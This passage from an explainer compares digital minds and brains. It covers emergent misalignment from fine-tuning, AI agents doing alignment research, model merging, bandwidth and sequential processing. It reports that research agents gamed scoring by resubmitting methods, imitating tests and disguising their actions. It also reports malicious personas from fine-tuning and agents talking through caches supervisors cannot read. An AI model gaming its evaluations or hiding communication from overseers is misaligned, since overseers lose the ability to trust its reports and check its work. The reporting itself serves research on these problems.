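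To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a second network to break GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning, then tested the 1,000 whose activation had increased most by steering models with them. Ten had a strong influence on misalignment, and the most powerful seemed to represent a toxic character. Steering the original model towards this feature made it malicious, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it made them less malicious. The model had apparently learned about such characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened one of them, along with that character's other habits.

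This explanation suggests repairing the model by keeping the character from growing stronger during fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when Runjin Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait's direction in 2025, training shifted the model along other directions that represented the same trait. Removing a whole group of related directions worked better, and the misalignment did not return during a second pass through the training data.

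Wang and colleagues used a simpler repair, fine-tuning on about 200 examples of good behaviour, to fully suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found similarly quick recoveries, but they depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the lengths were matched, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned. A quick repair may therefore be weak evidence that the problem has been removed.

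Emergent misalignment also occurs less consistently across models than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. In one run, one of those two models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill after eight of 40 training steps, before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that eventually became misaligned, stopping early kept at least 90% of the skill, with no statistically significant difference in misalignment from a model trained on secure code, though a small effect could remain.

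Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that improved general behaviour while fitting the training examples equally well. Both results could be right, because a model that stops training early fits its examples slightly less closely. An engineer may therefore have to accept slightly less skill at the trained task to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

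Domingues and colleagues think that a single misalignment score leaves out much of what fine-tuning changes in a model. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. They also describe earlier work in which a model passed the usual tests after a supposed fix but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled its training data.

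### Keeping the copies that pass the tests

An engineer who can't predict the effects of an edit can still use trial and error on many copies, with a snapshot of the original to fall back on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, with AI agents in place of the engineers.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in language models with about two to seven billion weights. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and social bias. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper about it. After a separate program had checked the code, the agent fine-tuned a copy of the model for about 30 minutes on one chip,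 and another program scored the result. The five agents could see one another's attempts.

Each failure had three to five tests that counted towards the score. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new result}-\text{old result}}{1-\text{old result}}$$

A rise from 60% to 70% therefore scores 0.25. The program combined the scores by multiplying them and taking the corresponding root, so an edit got zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. It also rejected any edit that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

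The agents reduced all ten failures. The top edit for each also improved performance on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in two comparison runs on the tendency to give in to users, the full set-up achieved only 23% and 29% of the possible improvement. The methods also failed to generalise when the agents had only one test to improve, so the results depend on having several good tests.

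Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But being able to make that many attempts and keep only the best is an advantage of copying and restoring a model.

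The agents started this search from published methods and rarely strayed far from them. In the work on giving in to users, 98% of their proposals relied on the same basic technique. The agents understood enough to guess which kinds of training might help, but didn't need to know which weights would change.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that score, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviour the audit doesn't cover. Two of the three researchers work in Anthropic programmes or teams, and the company has an interest in showing that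 its models can do this work.

A search like this can also reward cheating. A monitor caught the agents breaking the rules in 39 of the 1,601 edits they proposed. Most often they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and some imitated the tests in their training data or tried to disguise what they were doing. None of these attempts became a reported result. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about honest errors. Much AI safety research involves judgements that no test can settle, and agents could produce convincing work with mistakes that neither they nor people notice. Chen and colleagues chose failures for which good tests existed partly to avoid this problem.

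A mind that edits itself may lose the wish to undo a bad change. Sotala gives the example of an upload that is distressed by its friends' deaths and edits itself to believe they are still alive, after which it sees nothing to repair. Writers on AI call this wireheading, which means changing oneself so that one's goals seem achieved when they aren't. A snapshot helps only if someone other than the altered mind can decide to restore it, or if the mind tests changes on copies before adopting them.

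### What people can change in a brain

People edit their brains all the time by learning, and they are better than ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, at working out what else a new fact changes. Someone who hears that a restaurant has moved across town will usually leave earlier and take a different bus to get there. But a person can't choose which synapses change, forget something at will, or go back to the brain they had last week.

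Drugs change the brain more directly and less selectively. A drug acts wherever its target molecules are, which may be in many regions with different functions, so side effects are common. Electrical stimulation is more local. Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease by placing electrodes deep in the brain, and the current can reduce tremor within minutes. Doctors can adjust the current or turn it off, much as an engineer can with activation steering. The current can also affect speech or mood because it reaches neighbouring cells.

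The most precise edits have been to the memories of mice. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues at MIT gave mice a false memory. They had modified the mice so that cells in a part of the brain important for memory would respond to light if they had been active during a chosen period. They tagged the cells that were active while the mice explored a harmless box. The next day they put the mice in a different box and gave them electric shocks while shining light on the tagged cells. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze in fear more than control mice did, though they had never been shocked there. The following year researchers in the same laboratory changed the emotion attached to a memory. They took male mice that had been shocked and reactivated the cells that held the memory of the shock while the mice spent time with females. Switching on those cells later attracted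 the mice instead of repelling them.

The researchers did this without reading the memories, by noting which cells were active at the right time, much as AI researchers find a steering direction by comparing activations. So some deliberate editing is possible in brains too, but each mouse needed genetic tools and an optical fibre in its head, and the researchers could not restore its brain to its earlier state or try ten different edits on the same animal.

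### Editing an upload

In fly simulations built from wiring maps, researchers can already silence any neuron, cut any connection, and rerun the model from exactly the same starting point. Such experiments would be very hard in a living fly. Researchers can also edit the model's reflexes, but the maps don't record how strong each synapse is, so the model probably lacks most of what the original fly had learned and may have no memories to edit.

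The makers of a human upload would have complete access to its memories. In the excerpt at AI Impacts, Bostrom suggests that experimenters could also add neurons to an upload or make its cells more or less excitable. Sotala adds that an upload could imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. People can already make these crude interventions in brains, but in an upload the experimenter could undo them.

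Sotala expects an upload to be harder to edit than an AI system that engineers have built to be easy to understand and that might even read its own design documents. The brain has no such documents, and people may learn to copy a brain before they understand how it works. Today's language models fall in between, because engineers designed their architecture and chose their training but did not design their weights.

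An upload would be even harder to edit than a language model. Finding a steering direction might work in much the same way, because an experimenter could record the activity of every simulated neuron. Fine-tuning would be harder because backpropagation relies on small changes in a weight having small effects, whereas a slightly stronger synapse may do nothing or may make a neuron fire an extra spike. Approximations get around this problem in small networks of spiking neurons, but nobody knows whether they would work on a whole brain.

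Testing edits to an upload would also be slower. Chen and colleagues' agents could fine-tune a small model in half an hour and then put it through a fixed set of tests. With an upload running at human speed, it might take weeks to discover that an edit had damaged its judgement or its friendships, and each extra copy would need far more computing power than a small language model does. An experimenter who kept the best of 150 edited uploads would also have to decide what to do with the other 149, each of which might remember being the original person and object to being deleted.

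## How fast minds and their parts can communicate

An edit that improves one copy of a digital mind is more useful if the other copies can get it quickly. Communication speed also matters within a single mind, because brain regions and chips must wait for the results they need from other parts. Within a brain, signals travel along axons, while people communicate with each other mostly through speech. Computers use wires and optical fibre both internally and to communicate with each other.

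### How far apart the parts of a mind can be

Axons carry spikes at 120 metres per second or less, while light covers about 300 million metres in a second. In the excerpt at AI Impacts, Bostrom turns this difference into a limit on size. He asks how large a system can be if a signal has to get from any part to any other and back within 10 milliseconds. Each direction then gets 5 milliseconds, so the two most distant parts of a brain can be at most 120 × 0.005 = 0.6 metres apart. A sphere of that diameter has a volume of

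$$\frac{\pi}{6}\times 0.6^3\approx 0.11\text{ cubic metres}$$

He gives about 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres for an electronic system, the size of a dwarf planet. This is the volume of a sphere about 1,050 kilometres across, and it assumes that signals travel at roughly 70% of the speed of light, a realistic speed for cables. The two volumes differ so much because volume grows with the cube of the signal's speed.

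The limit of 0.11 cubic metres for brains is more than 80 times the volume of a human brain, but only thick axons with fatty insulation carry signals at close to 120 metres per second. Many of the long axons that connect distant parts of the brain carry signals at closer to 10 metres per second. At that speed, the sphere shrinks to 5 centimetres across, about a twentieth of a human brain's volume, so much of the human brain's wiring is already too slow to meet Bostrom's test. Thicker axons would help, but an insulated axon must be about twice as wide to carry signals twice as fast, which gives it about four times the cross-section. A brain full of fast axons would therefore be bigger, and its signals would have further to travel.

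The ten-millisecond limit on round trips also suits the speed of brains. A neuron firing at its peak rate of 200 spikes per second fires twice in that time, while Bostrom's 2 GHz processor goes through 20 million clock cycles. If the processor's signals had to make the round trip within two clock cycles, the whole machine could be only about 10 centimetres across. So when the parts of a task constantly depend on each other's results, an enormous computer can still keep up with a brain, but it would have to be about as compact as a brain to work millions of times faster.

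### Why moving data holds computers back

Most delays inside a data centre come from the equipment rather than the distance. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives figures for the A100, an NVIDIA chip that runs at up to 1.41 GHz. Fetching a number takes about 30 clock cycles from the nearest memory on the chip and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. Any matrix multiplication, however small, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. A signal in optical fibre travels 900 metres in that time. A message typically takes a few microseconds to reach another machine in the same building, and at least 5 milliseconds to reach a data centre 1,000 kilometres away.

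Bandwidth also falls with distance. NVIDIA's H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its own memory. It can send about 450 gigabytes per second to other chips in the same machine, but a standard network link to other machines carries 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second. Newer chips have faster links, but they also do more arithmetic.

These rates seem slow compared with the speed of a chip's arithmetic. An H100 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but its memory supplies only 1.7 trillion of them per second. To run at full speed, the chip has to use each number it fetches from memory in almost 600 operations, or about 40,000 if the number arrives over the network. Generating a token uses each weight in only two operations, so a chip reading weights from memory has to process about 300 tokens at once to reach full speed. This is why operators run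 so many copies in step.

Larger computers have more trouble keeping communication between their parts fast. Linking every pair of processors directly takes 45 cables for ten processors and almost 500,000 for 1,000. Switches avoid most of that cabling, but AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that the number of connections still has to grow faster than the number of processors if communication is to stay quick. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s, it used only 38% to 43% of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity, partly because the chips had to wait for data. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, published that year by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, estimates that under its baseline assumptions a three-month training run starts to lose a lot of efficiency above about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, roughly a hundred times the largest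 run at the time. It adds that larger batches of data or differently shaped models might move the limit.

AI Impacts notes that brains also use a substantial part of their energy for communication, sending spikes along axons. The corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, has about 200 million axons. If each axon carried five spikes per second and each spike conveyed 2 bits, the bundle would carry 2 gigabits per second, 1/200 of what one network link between two machines carries.

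The brain does much better over short distances. As Cannell argued, it benefits from keeping its memory where it computes. If its 100 trillion synapses each pass on one signal per second, it would take about 60 H100s just to fetch weights from memory as often as the synapses use theirs. The digital advantage in internal communication is therefore clearest over long distances.

### How much people can tell each other

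Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, estimated how much information speech carries in 17 languages. They recorded 170 people reading versions of the same 15 short texts in their native languages and measured syllables per second, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. They used separate written sources to calculate how many bits a syllable carries, given the syllable before it in the same word. A syllable carries 5 bits if guessing it means choosing among 32 equally likely syllables, and 8 bits if there are 256 (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*).

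A syllable carries an average of 4.8 bits of information in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese. But people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less, so speech conveys information at similar rates across languages, averaging 39 bits per second with a standard deviation of about 5.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour in general conveys about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character gives only about one bit of information to someone who has read the text so far, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. By the same method, a narrator who speaks 160 words a minute conveys 13 bits per second.

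The estimates of 13 and 39 bits per second differ partly because Coupé and colleagues left out long pauses, and partly because their measure uses less context. It predicts each syllable only from the previous one in the word, whereas a listener can use the whole conversation. The figure of 39 bits per second is therefore a high estimate of how much a listener learns from speech.

Slow fingers and tongues don't seem to be the main limit on how fast people communicate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One champion studied a cube for about 5.5 seconds. It could have been in any of about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so he took in about 11.8 bits per second. The cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly everything it receives. If the brain is the limit, an implant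 with faster electrodes might not help much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) recounts Zheng and Meister's half-joking prediction that typing through a brain implant with a huge number of channels may eventually be about as fast as a phone call.

Ten bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for choosing a response to a signal to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The estimate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, so hitting a key harder does not raise the rate. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument for conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

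Readers of a Language Log post, *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception* (2019), raised two objections to the speech study. First, its languages all come from Europe and Asia and leave out several of the world's largest language families, so the rate may not be universal. Second, the study's bits measure how hard a message is to predict, not what it means. "The bridge is unsafe" may take two seconds to say and matter more than an hour of small talk. Coupé and colleagues checked their measure against one based on how many syllables each language needs to express the same content, and found a correlation of 0.91. That supports the comparison between languages, but it doesn't mean that bits measure knowledge.

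### How copies pool their training

Copies of a neural network can exchange weights as well as words. Engineers often arrange the copies in a ring to average their weight changes during training. With four copies, each cuts its list of changes into quarters. In every round, each copy passes one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. After three rounds, each copy holds one quarter that includes everybody's changes, and three more rounds send the finished quarters to everyone. Each copy has then sent six quarters, or 1.5 times the full list. For *n* copies, the amount is

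$$\frac{2(n-1)}{n}\times\text{the size of the list}$$

so no copy ever sends more than twice the list, even in a group of thousands. People who want to hear from everyone have to take turns. If 1,000 people each talk for a minute, the meeting lasts almost 17 hours.

Hinton's picture of thousands of copies studying thousands of datasets suggests that learning speeds up in proportion to the number of copies. It does so only up to a point. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2018 that the number of training steps a network needs follows, to a good approximation,

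$$S=S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_c}{B}\right)$$

where *B* is the amount of data that all the copies together study in each step, and *B<sub>c</sub>* is a critical amount that depends on the task. When *B* equals *B<sub>c</sub>*, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. Ten times as many copies would bring that down to 1.1 times the minimum, a saving of only 45%. Averaging over more data gives a more accurate slope, but the slope describes only the immediate surroundings of the current weights, so the network still has to take many steps one after another.

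### Forty seconds or 13,000 years

The difference in bandwidth looks very large. The table shows how long different channels would take to carry a trillion 16-bit weights, or 16 trillion bits.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Links between H100s in one machine | 3.6 trillion | 4 seconds |
| One network link between machines | 400 billion | 40 seconds |
| Typical American home connection, from The New York Times | 262 million | 17 hours |
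| Speech, from Coupé and colleagues | 39 | 13,000 years |
| Human behaviour, from Zheng and Meister | 10 | 51,000 years |

A large model sits on many chips, and if 1,000 of them each have their own link, the transfer takes 0.04 seconds instead of 40. But the comparison counts every bit of every weight as knowledge, and most of them aren't. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, a speaker would need about 1,600 years to recite what a trillion weights can hold, an eighth of the time needed to recite every bit of the weights.

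Human knowledge may be much smaller. Bostrom mentions an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, which would take about 300 days to speak nonstop at 39 bits per second. Education takes far longer, so if the estimate is anywhere near right, slow speech only partly explains why teaching is slow. The rest of the time goes to the learner understanding and practising what the teacher says.

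Copies of a digital mind can share what one of them has learned by sending the changes to its weights. Suppose one copy has studied a textbook of 150,000 words. The text takes up about 0.9 megabytes, while a full list of changes to a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, about two million times as much. The list is still worth sending because a copy that receives it doesn't have to study the book. People can send each other books as quickly as computers can, but they can't send the changes that reading a book made to their brains.

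Forty seconds is about 1% of an hour, so bandwidth would hardly limit Bostrom's billion copies that synchronise every hour. The hard part is turning an hour of varied experience into changes that improve the model without damaging its existing knowledge. Most deployed agents don't attempt this and instead exchange text through messages, shared files or databases.

Some companies come closer on narrow tasks. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, described how it retrains the model that suggests code as people type, using records of which suggestions they accept. The service handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed an hour and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. A user's acceptance is a quick and clear signal, but an agent that has spent an hour on a legal dispute may get no such signal for months.

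Slow communication might have a benefit. The blog post *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* argues that because people have to rebuild knowledge in their own heads, they understand it in different ways, and that this variety makes them creative. The post offers little direct evidence, but language models share mistakes, so it is reasonable to worry that digital minds would lack this variety, especially copies that average every update and so stay identical.

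### Training with fewer exchanges

Copies don't have to average after every step. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Every copy starts from the same weights, *θ*, and trains alone on its own data for about 500 steps, which takes copy *i* to new weights *θ<sub>i</sub>*. The copies then average how far each of them has moved and start again from

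$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i-\theta)$$

The number *η* sets how far to move in the average direction. The full method also carries over some of the direction from previous rounds, which steadies training.

If a step takes 10 seconds and an exchange takes 40, copies that exchange after every step spend 80% of their time waiting, while copies that exchange every 500 steps spend less than 1%. In Douillard and colleagues' experiments, eight groups of chips trained language models of up to 400 million weights about as well as with constant exchange, with 500 times less communication. Such results aren't guaranteed, because after the first step the copies are at different points, and a slope that is right for one may be wrong for another. A 2025 study by Zachary Charles and colleagues found that a well-tuned version of the method scaled better with model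 size than ordinary training did.

The start-up Prime Intellect tested the approach over the internet in 2024. It trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines across three continents. Up to 14 groups of chips worked at a time, and groups joined and left during the run. The chips spent 83% to 96% of the time computing. The run shows that digital minds can learn together across oceans, but it doesn't show that the largest models, which are far bigger, can do so without losing efficiency.

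### Merging networks that trained apart

Averaging becomes less reliable the longer networks train apart, and it can fail completely if they never had the same starting point. Take a network with two units that calculates the size of a number, ignoring its sign:

$$y=r(w_1x)+r(w_2x)$$

where *r* turns negative values into zero. With weights of 1 and −1, the first unit handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones. A second network with weights of −1 and 1 does exactly the same job with the units swapped. The average of the two has weights of 0 and 0, and gives the answer 0 to everything. A layer with thousands of units can have the same skills in an astronomical number of different orders.

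Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2022 that this problem is sometimes solvable. Their method, Git Re-Basin, reorders one network's units to match the other's before averaging. They used it to merge two independently trained image classifiers with no drop in performance, whatever weight each received in the average, though the method worked best on wide networks and a fairly easy task.

Merging works much better when the networks are fine-tuned versions of one original. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged image models fine-tuned from the same weights with different settings. The average, which they called a model soup, reached 90.94% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test, a record at the time. In 2024, Prateek Yadav and colleagues merged up to eight specialised language models, with 1 billion to 64 billion weights each, and found that merging worked better with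 larger models and better original models. Conflicts between tasks remain, as they do with task vectors.

Sotala imagined digital minds passing around skill modules. In the extreme case he describes, a population keeps nearly all its skills in a few shared modules and each mind learns very little for itself. The nearest thing today to such a module is a small fine-tuning file, which works only on the model it was trained for. In such a file, a rank-32 correction to a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns takes up about 0.4% of the space of the full matrix. For a model with a trillion weights, the file might be 8 gigabytes, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link carries in about 0.16 seconds.

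An upload would find it even harder to copy another person's skills, because no two brains have matching neurons. Two copies of the same upload would start with matching synapses, but the proof that averaging preserves learning applies to small gradient descent steps. Nobody knows whether synapses change in a way that would let two copies merge a week of separate memories by averaging their synapse strengths.

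### Sending internal states instead of words

Models can also share what they are currently thinking about without changing any weights. As a language model reads, it stores lists of numbers called keys and values for each token at each layer, for later use. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, this cache takes up about 2.6 million bits per token. The token itself takes only 17 bits to send, because it is one choice from a vocabulary of about 128,000. Sending the cache therefore transfers about 150,000 times as much data as sending the text. Over a 400-gigabit link, the cache for 1,000 tokens would take under 7 milliseconds. Operators already move caches between identical copies, so that some chips can specialise in reading prompts and others in writing replies.

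Several experiments in 2025 used internal states as messages between agents. Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li paused one model partway through its layers, combined its activations with those of another, and let it continue. This performed up to 27% better than exchanging text and used less than a quarter of the computing. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained a small network to translate one model's cache into a form that a model with a different architecture could use, and to select which layers should receive it. Accuracy was about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than when the models exchanged text, and answers came about twice as fast.

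Jiaru Zou and colleagues went further in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, where agents reason without writing out their steps. Each agent feeds its last internal state back in as its next input, instead of choosing a token, and then passes its whole cache to the next agent. This needs no extra training, but the agents must share an architecture. Across nine tests, accuracy was up to 14.6% higher than a single model's, but on average only about 3% to 5% higher than that of agents that exchanged text. The agents also wrote 71% to 84% fewer tokens than the text-based ones and finished about four times as fast. Most of the time saved is time they would have spent writing, since sending text takes almost no time.

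The method has drawbacks that text doesn't. Every ordered pair of different models needs its own translator, so ten models would need 90, unless somebody devises a common format that every model can translate to and from. Caches take up a lot of memory. People can't read them, so a supervisor can't check what the agents are telling each other or see where a mistake started, and a human colleague can't join the conversation.

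The gains are also small for the increase in bandwidth. In *Cache-to-Cache*, sending perhaps 100,000 times as much data raised accuracy by a few points, which suggests that words already carried most of what the receiving model could use. The models tested were mostly small, answered short questions, and had little or no training in using the new channel, so models that learned to communicate this way from the start might gain more. But if narrow channels were the main reason groups of minds work badly together, as Yudkowsky and Smith suppose, widening the channel this much should have helped more.

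## How many sequential steps a brain can take

A faster link can't reduce the number of steps that must be done in order. How many of these steps a brain can take in a given time depends mainly on how quickly its neurons respond to each other. Bostrom compares a neuron, which fires at most about 200 times per second, with a 2 GHz processor, which runs ten million times faster. In the excerpt at AI Impacts, he infers from the slowness of neurons that anything a brain does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen.

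A neuron firing 200 times per second spikes every 5 milliseconds, which allows at most 200 sequential steps in a second. Bostrom's lower figure makes sense because most neurons fire well below their peak rate and signals take time to travel between them. He considers this limit a real handicap because many of the most useful algorithms in computer science are hard to run in parallel.

### The hundred-step rule

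The argument is older than Bostrom's book. In *Computational Constraints from Biology* (1984), the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that intelligent activity seems to involve few sequential steps. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986), he put the number at about 100 for simple behaviours and called this the 100-step rule.

In *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) estimate that the brain takes roughly a hundred sequential steps to name a picture or decide whether a sound is an English noun. They divide the time people need for either task, about half a second, by the few milliseconds a neuron needs to respond to its inputs. The best AI programs of the 1980s took millions of steps on the same tasks and could handle far fewer cases.

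A brain can manage with so few steps only if it does a great deal in each one. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Bob threw a ball for charity." In their network, each meaning of a word has its own unit. Units for compatible meanings strengthen each other, and units for incompatible ones weaken each other. After "Bob threw a ball", the units for the common meanings are strongest, so the network interprets the words as Bob propelling a sphere. The words "for charity" then strengthen the "dance" meaning of "ball". This weakens the "sphere" meaning, which leaves the "propel" meaning of "threw" without an object, and the network settles on Bob hosting a dance. All the units adjust at once, so the network needs only a few rounds to settle. A program that tried every combination of meanings in turn would have to check more than a thousand combinations for a sentence with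 ten ambiguous words, even if each had only two meanings.

Extra neurons can't always replace extra steps. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If the brain had a separate neuron to check for a line between every pair of points, it would need about a million times a million neurons, ten times as many as it has. A brain must therefore take several steps to solve some problems that a large enough network could solve in one.

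Feldman used the rule to argue against psychologists who thought of the mind as a conventional computer program. A brain that fetched and carried out instructions one at a time would be too slow by many orders of magnitude. He and his colleagues knew that electronic circuits already switched about a million times faster than neurons, but the brain's wiring impressed them more. Each neuron connects to thousands of others, while a component on a chip of that time rarely fed more than six. They expected engineers to benefit from copying the brain's parallel methods, and today's neural networks, which compute whole layers in parallel, suggest they were right. Bostrom also starts from the slowness of neurons, but he concludes that machines have an advantage. This conclusion requires the further assumption that fast serial steps can do something valuable that parallel methods can't.

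### Recognising an animal in 150 milliseconds

Feldman's half-second includes the time it takes to speak or press a button. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, measured the brain's part more directly. They showed volunteers photographs that were new to them, each for 20 milliseconds, and asked them to respond only if the picture contained an animal. The volunteers were right 94% of the time and typically took 445 milliseconds to respond. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a difference between trials with and without an animal after about 150 milliseconds, so the brain must have done the necessary visual work by then.

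VanRullen (2008), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, describes an experiment that he and Thorpe designed to rule out the possibility that the difference came from the pictures themselves, since animals don't look like buildings or beaches. Sixteen people looked for animals in some blocks of trials and for vehicles in others, so the same photograph of a dog was a target in one block and a non-target in the next. The signals for targets and non-targets still diverged at about 150 milliseconds, which means the divergence reflected what the person had decided about the picture.

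Thorpe and Gautrais, in *Rapid Visual Processing using Spike Asynchrony*, calculate that most neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have time to fire only one spike at each stage of rapid visual processing. Some neurons in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, respond selectively to faces 80 to 100 milliseconds after a face appears. Information from the eye passes through roughly ten stages to reach them. Signals spend part of that time travelling, because axons within the cortex carry them at less than a metre per second. That leaves 5 to 10 milliseconds of computation per stage, and most neurons in the cortex fire fewer than 100 spikes per second, which is at most one every 10 milliseconds.

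Practice doesn't seem to reduce the number of stages. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization* (2001), Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks. Afterwards, the people categorised new scenes as fast as the familiar ones.

VanRullen also reports evidence that people make their quickest judgements without feedback from later stages. Volunteers had to respond to the letter P but not to R or B. On some trials a P appeared for 26 milliseconds, then R or B immediately replaced it. The volunteers were aware only of the second letter. Yet their fastest responses, over a period of about 25 milliseconds, were the same as if the P had stayed on the screen. The first wave of signals had apparently gone all the way through before those from the second letter could catch up. It took about another 100 milliseconds for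 responses to match what people consciously saw, and VanRullen thinks awareness needs feedback that this first wave doesn't provide.

These experiments are good evidence that a brain can make a useful judgement about a complicated picture in about ten steps, but weaker evidence that it can fully recognise an object in that time. As *Top-down modulation of visual processing and knowledge after 250 ms* points out, the volunteers knew in advance what to look for. Their brains could prepare to detect a few telltale features. Someone who reacts to a feature that animals usually have may not yet know which animal they are seeing.

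### From quick glances to slow thought

Planning a journey or checking a proof takes much longer than a second. The brain has feedback loops, so the result of one wave of activity can become the input to the next, and the number of steps grows for as long as the person keeps thinking. *Memory makes computation universal, remember?* (2024) adds that extra steps increase what a system can compute only if the system preserves its state from one step to the next.

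*Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits* (Hopfield, 2006) suggests how a brain might use these extra steps. The brain's fast circuits can often solve only easy problems and may give wrong answers to hard ones. But the pattern of activity in a wrong answer may reveal that it is wrong, which would explain why a misremembered name doesn't feel right. The brain can then adjust the input and use the same circuit again. A chess expert sees a few plausible moves at a glance, imagines making one of them, and sees the plausible replies with another glance. Each glance is quick and parallel, but the glances have to happen one after another.

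Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, propose a similar arrangement for conscious reasoning in general. In their model, huge numbers of neurons gather evidence in parallel for many possible mental actions. The actions compete until one wins and changes the contents of memory, which starts the next round. In ACT-R, a computer model of human thought with a similar cycle, each round usually takes 50 milliseconds. At that rate a person could take 72,000 steps in an hour, while a 2 GHz processor completes 72,000 clock cycles in 36 microseconds.

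### Why people think about one thing at a time

Psychologists have studied this serial stage by giving people two simple tasks almost at once, such as pressing one button to identify a tone and another to identify a letter. The second response is nearly always late, even though the tasks use different senses and hands. The neuroscientist Sébastien Marti describes the classic explanation, which divides each task into perception, a central decision and a movement. In this account, the brain can perceive one signal while it deals with another, but it can make only one decision at a time.

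Suppose each of a task's three stages takes 150 milliseconds, so a task on its own takes 450. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it at 200 milliseconds, counting from the tone. The decision about the tone lasts until 300 milliseconds, so the decision about the letter has to wait 100 milliseconds, and the response to the letter takes 550 milliseconds instead of 450.

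Recordings of brain activity fit this account fairly well. In *Brain Mechanisms of Serial and Parallel Processing during Dual-Task Performance*, Sigman and Dehaene (2008) found that a competing task left roughly the first 250 milliseconds of processing unaffected and delayed what came after. Vanderbilt University researchers scanned people's brains about five times per second during two overlapping tasks for *Serial Queuing of Information Processing in the Human Brain*. Activity for the two tasks appeared one after the other in a network of frontal and parietal regions involved in many kinds of demanding work. Offering people money to make both decisions at once doesn't remove the delay.

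The brain doesn't always finish one step before starting the next. Zylberberg and colleagues mention an experiment in which people had to add 2 to a number and then compare the result with 5. The participants seemed to start comparing before they had finished adding. Still, a person can't use the brain's billions of neurons to follow a hundred separate lines of reasoning at once, so the brain uses its parallel processing mostly to do each step well.

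### Losing track and making mistakes

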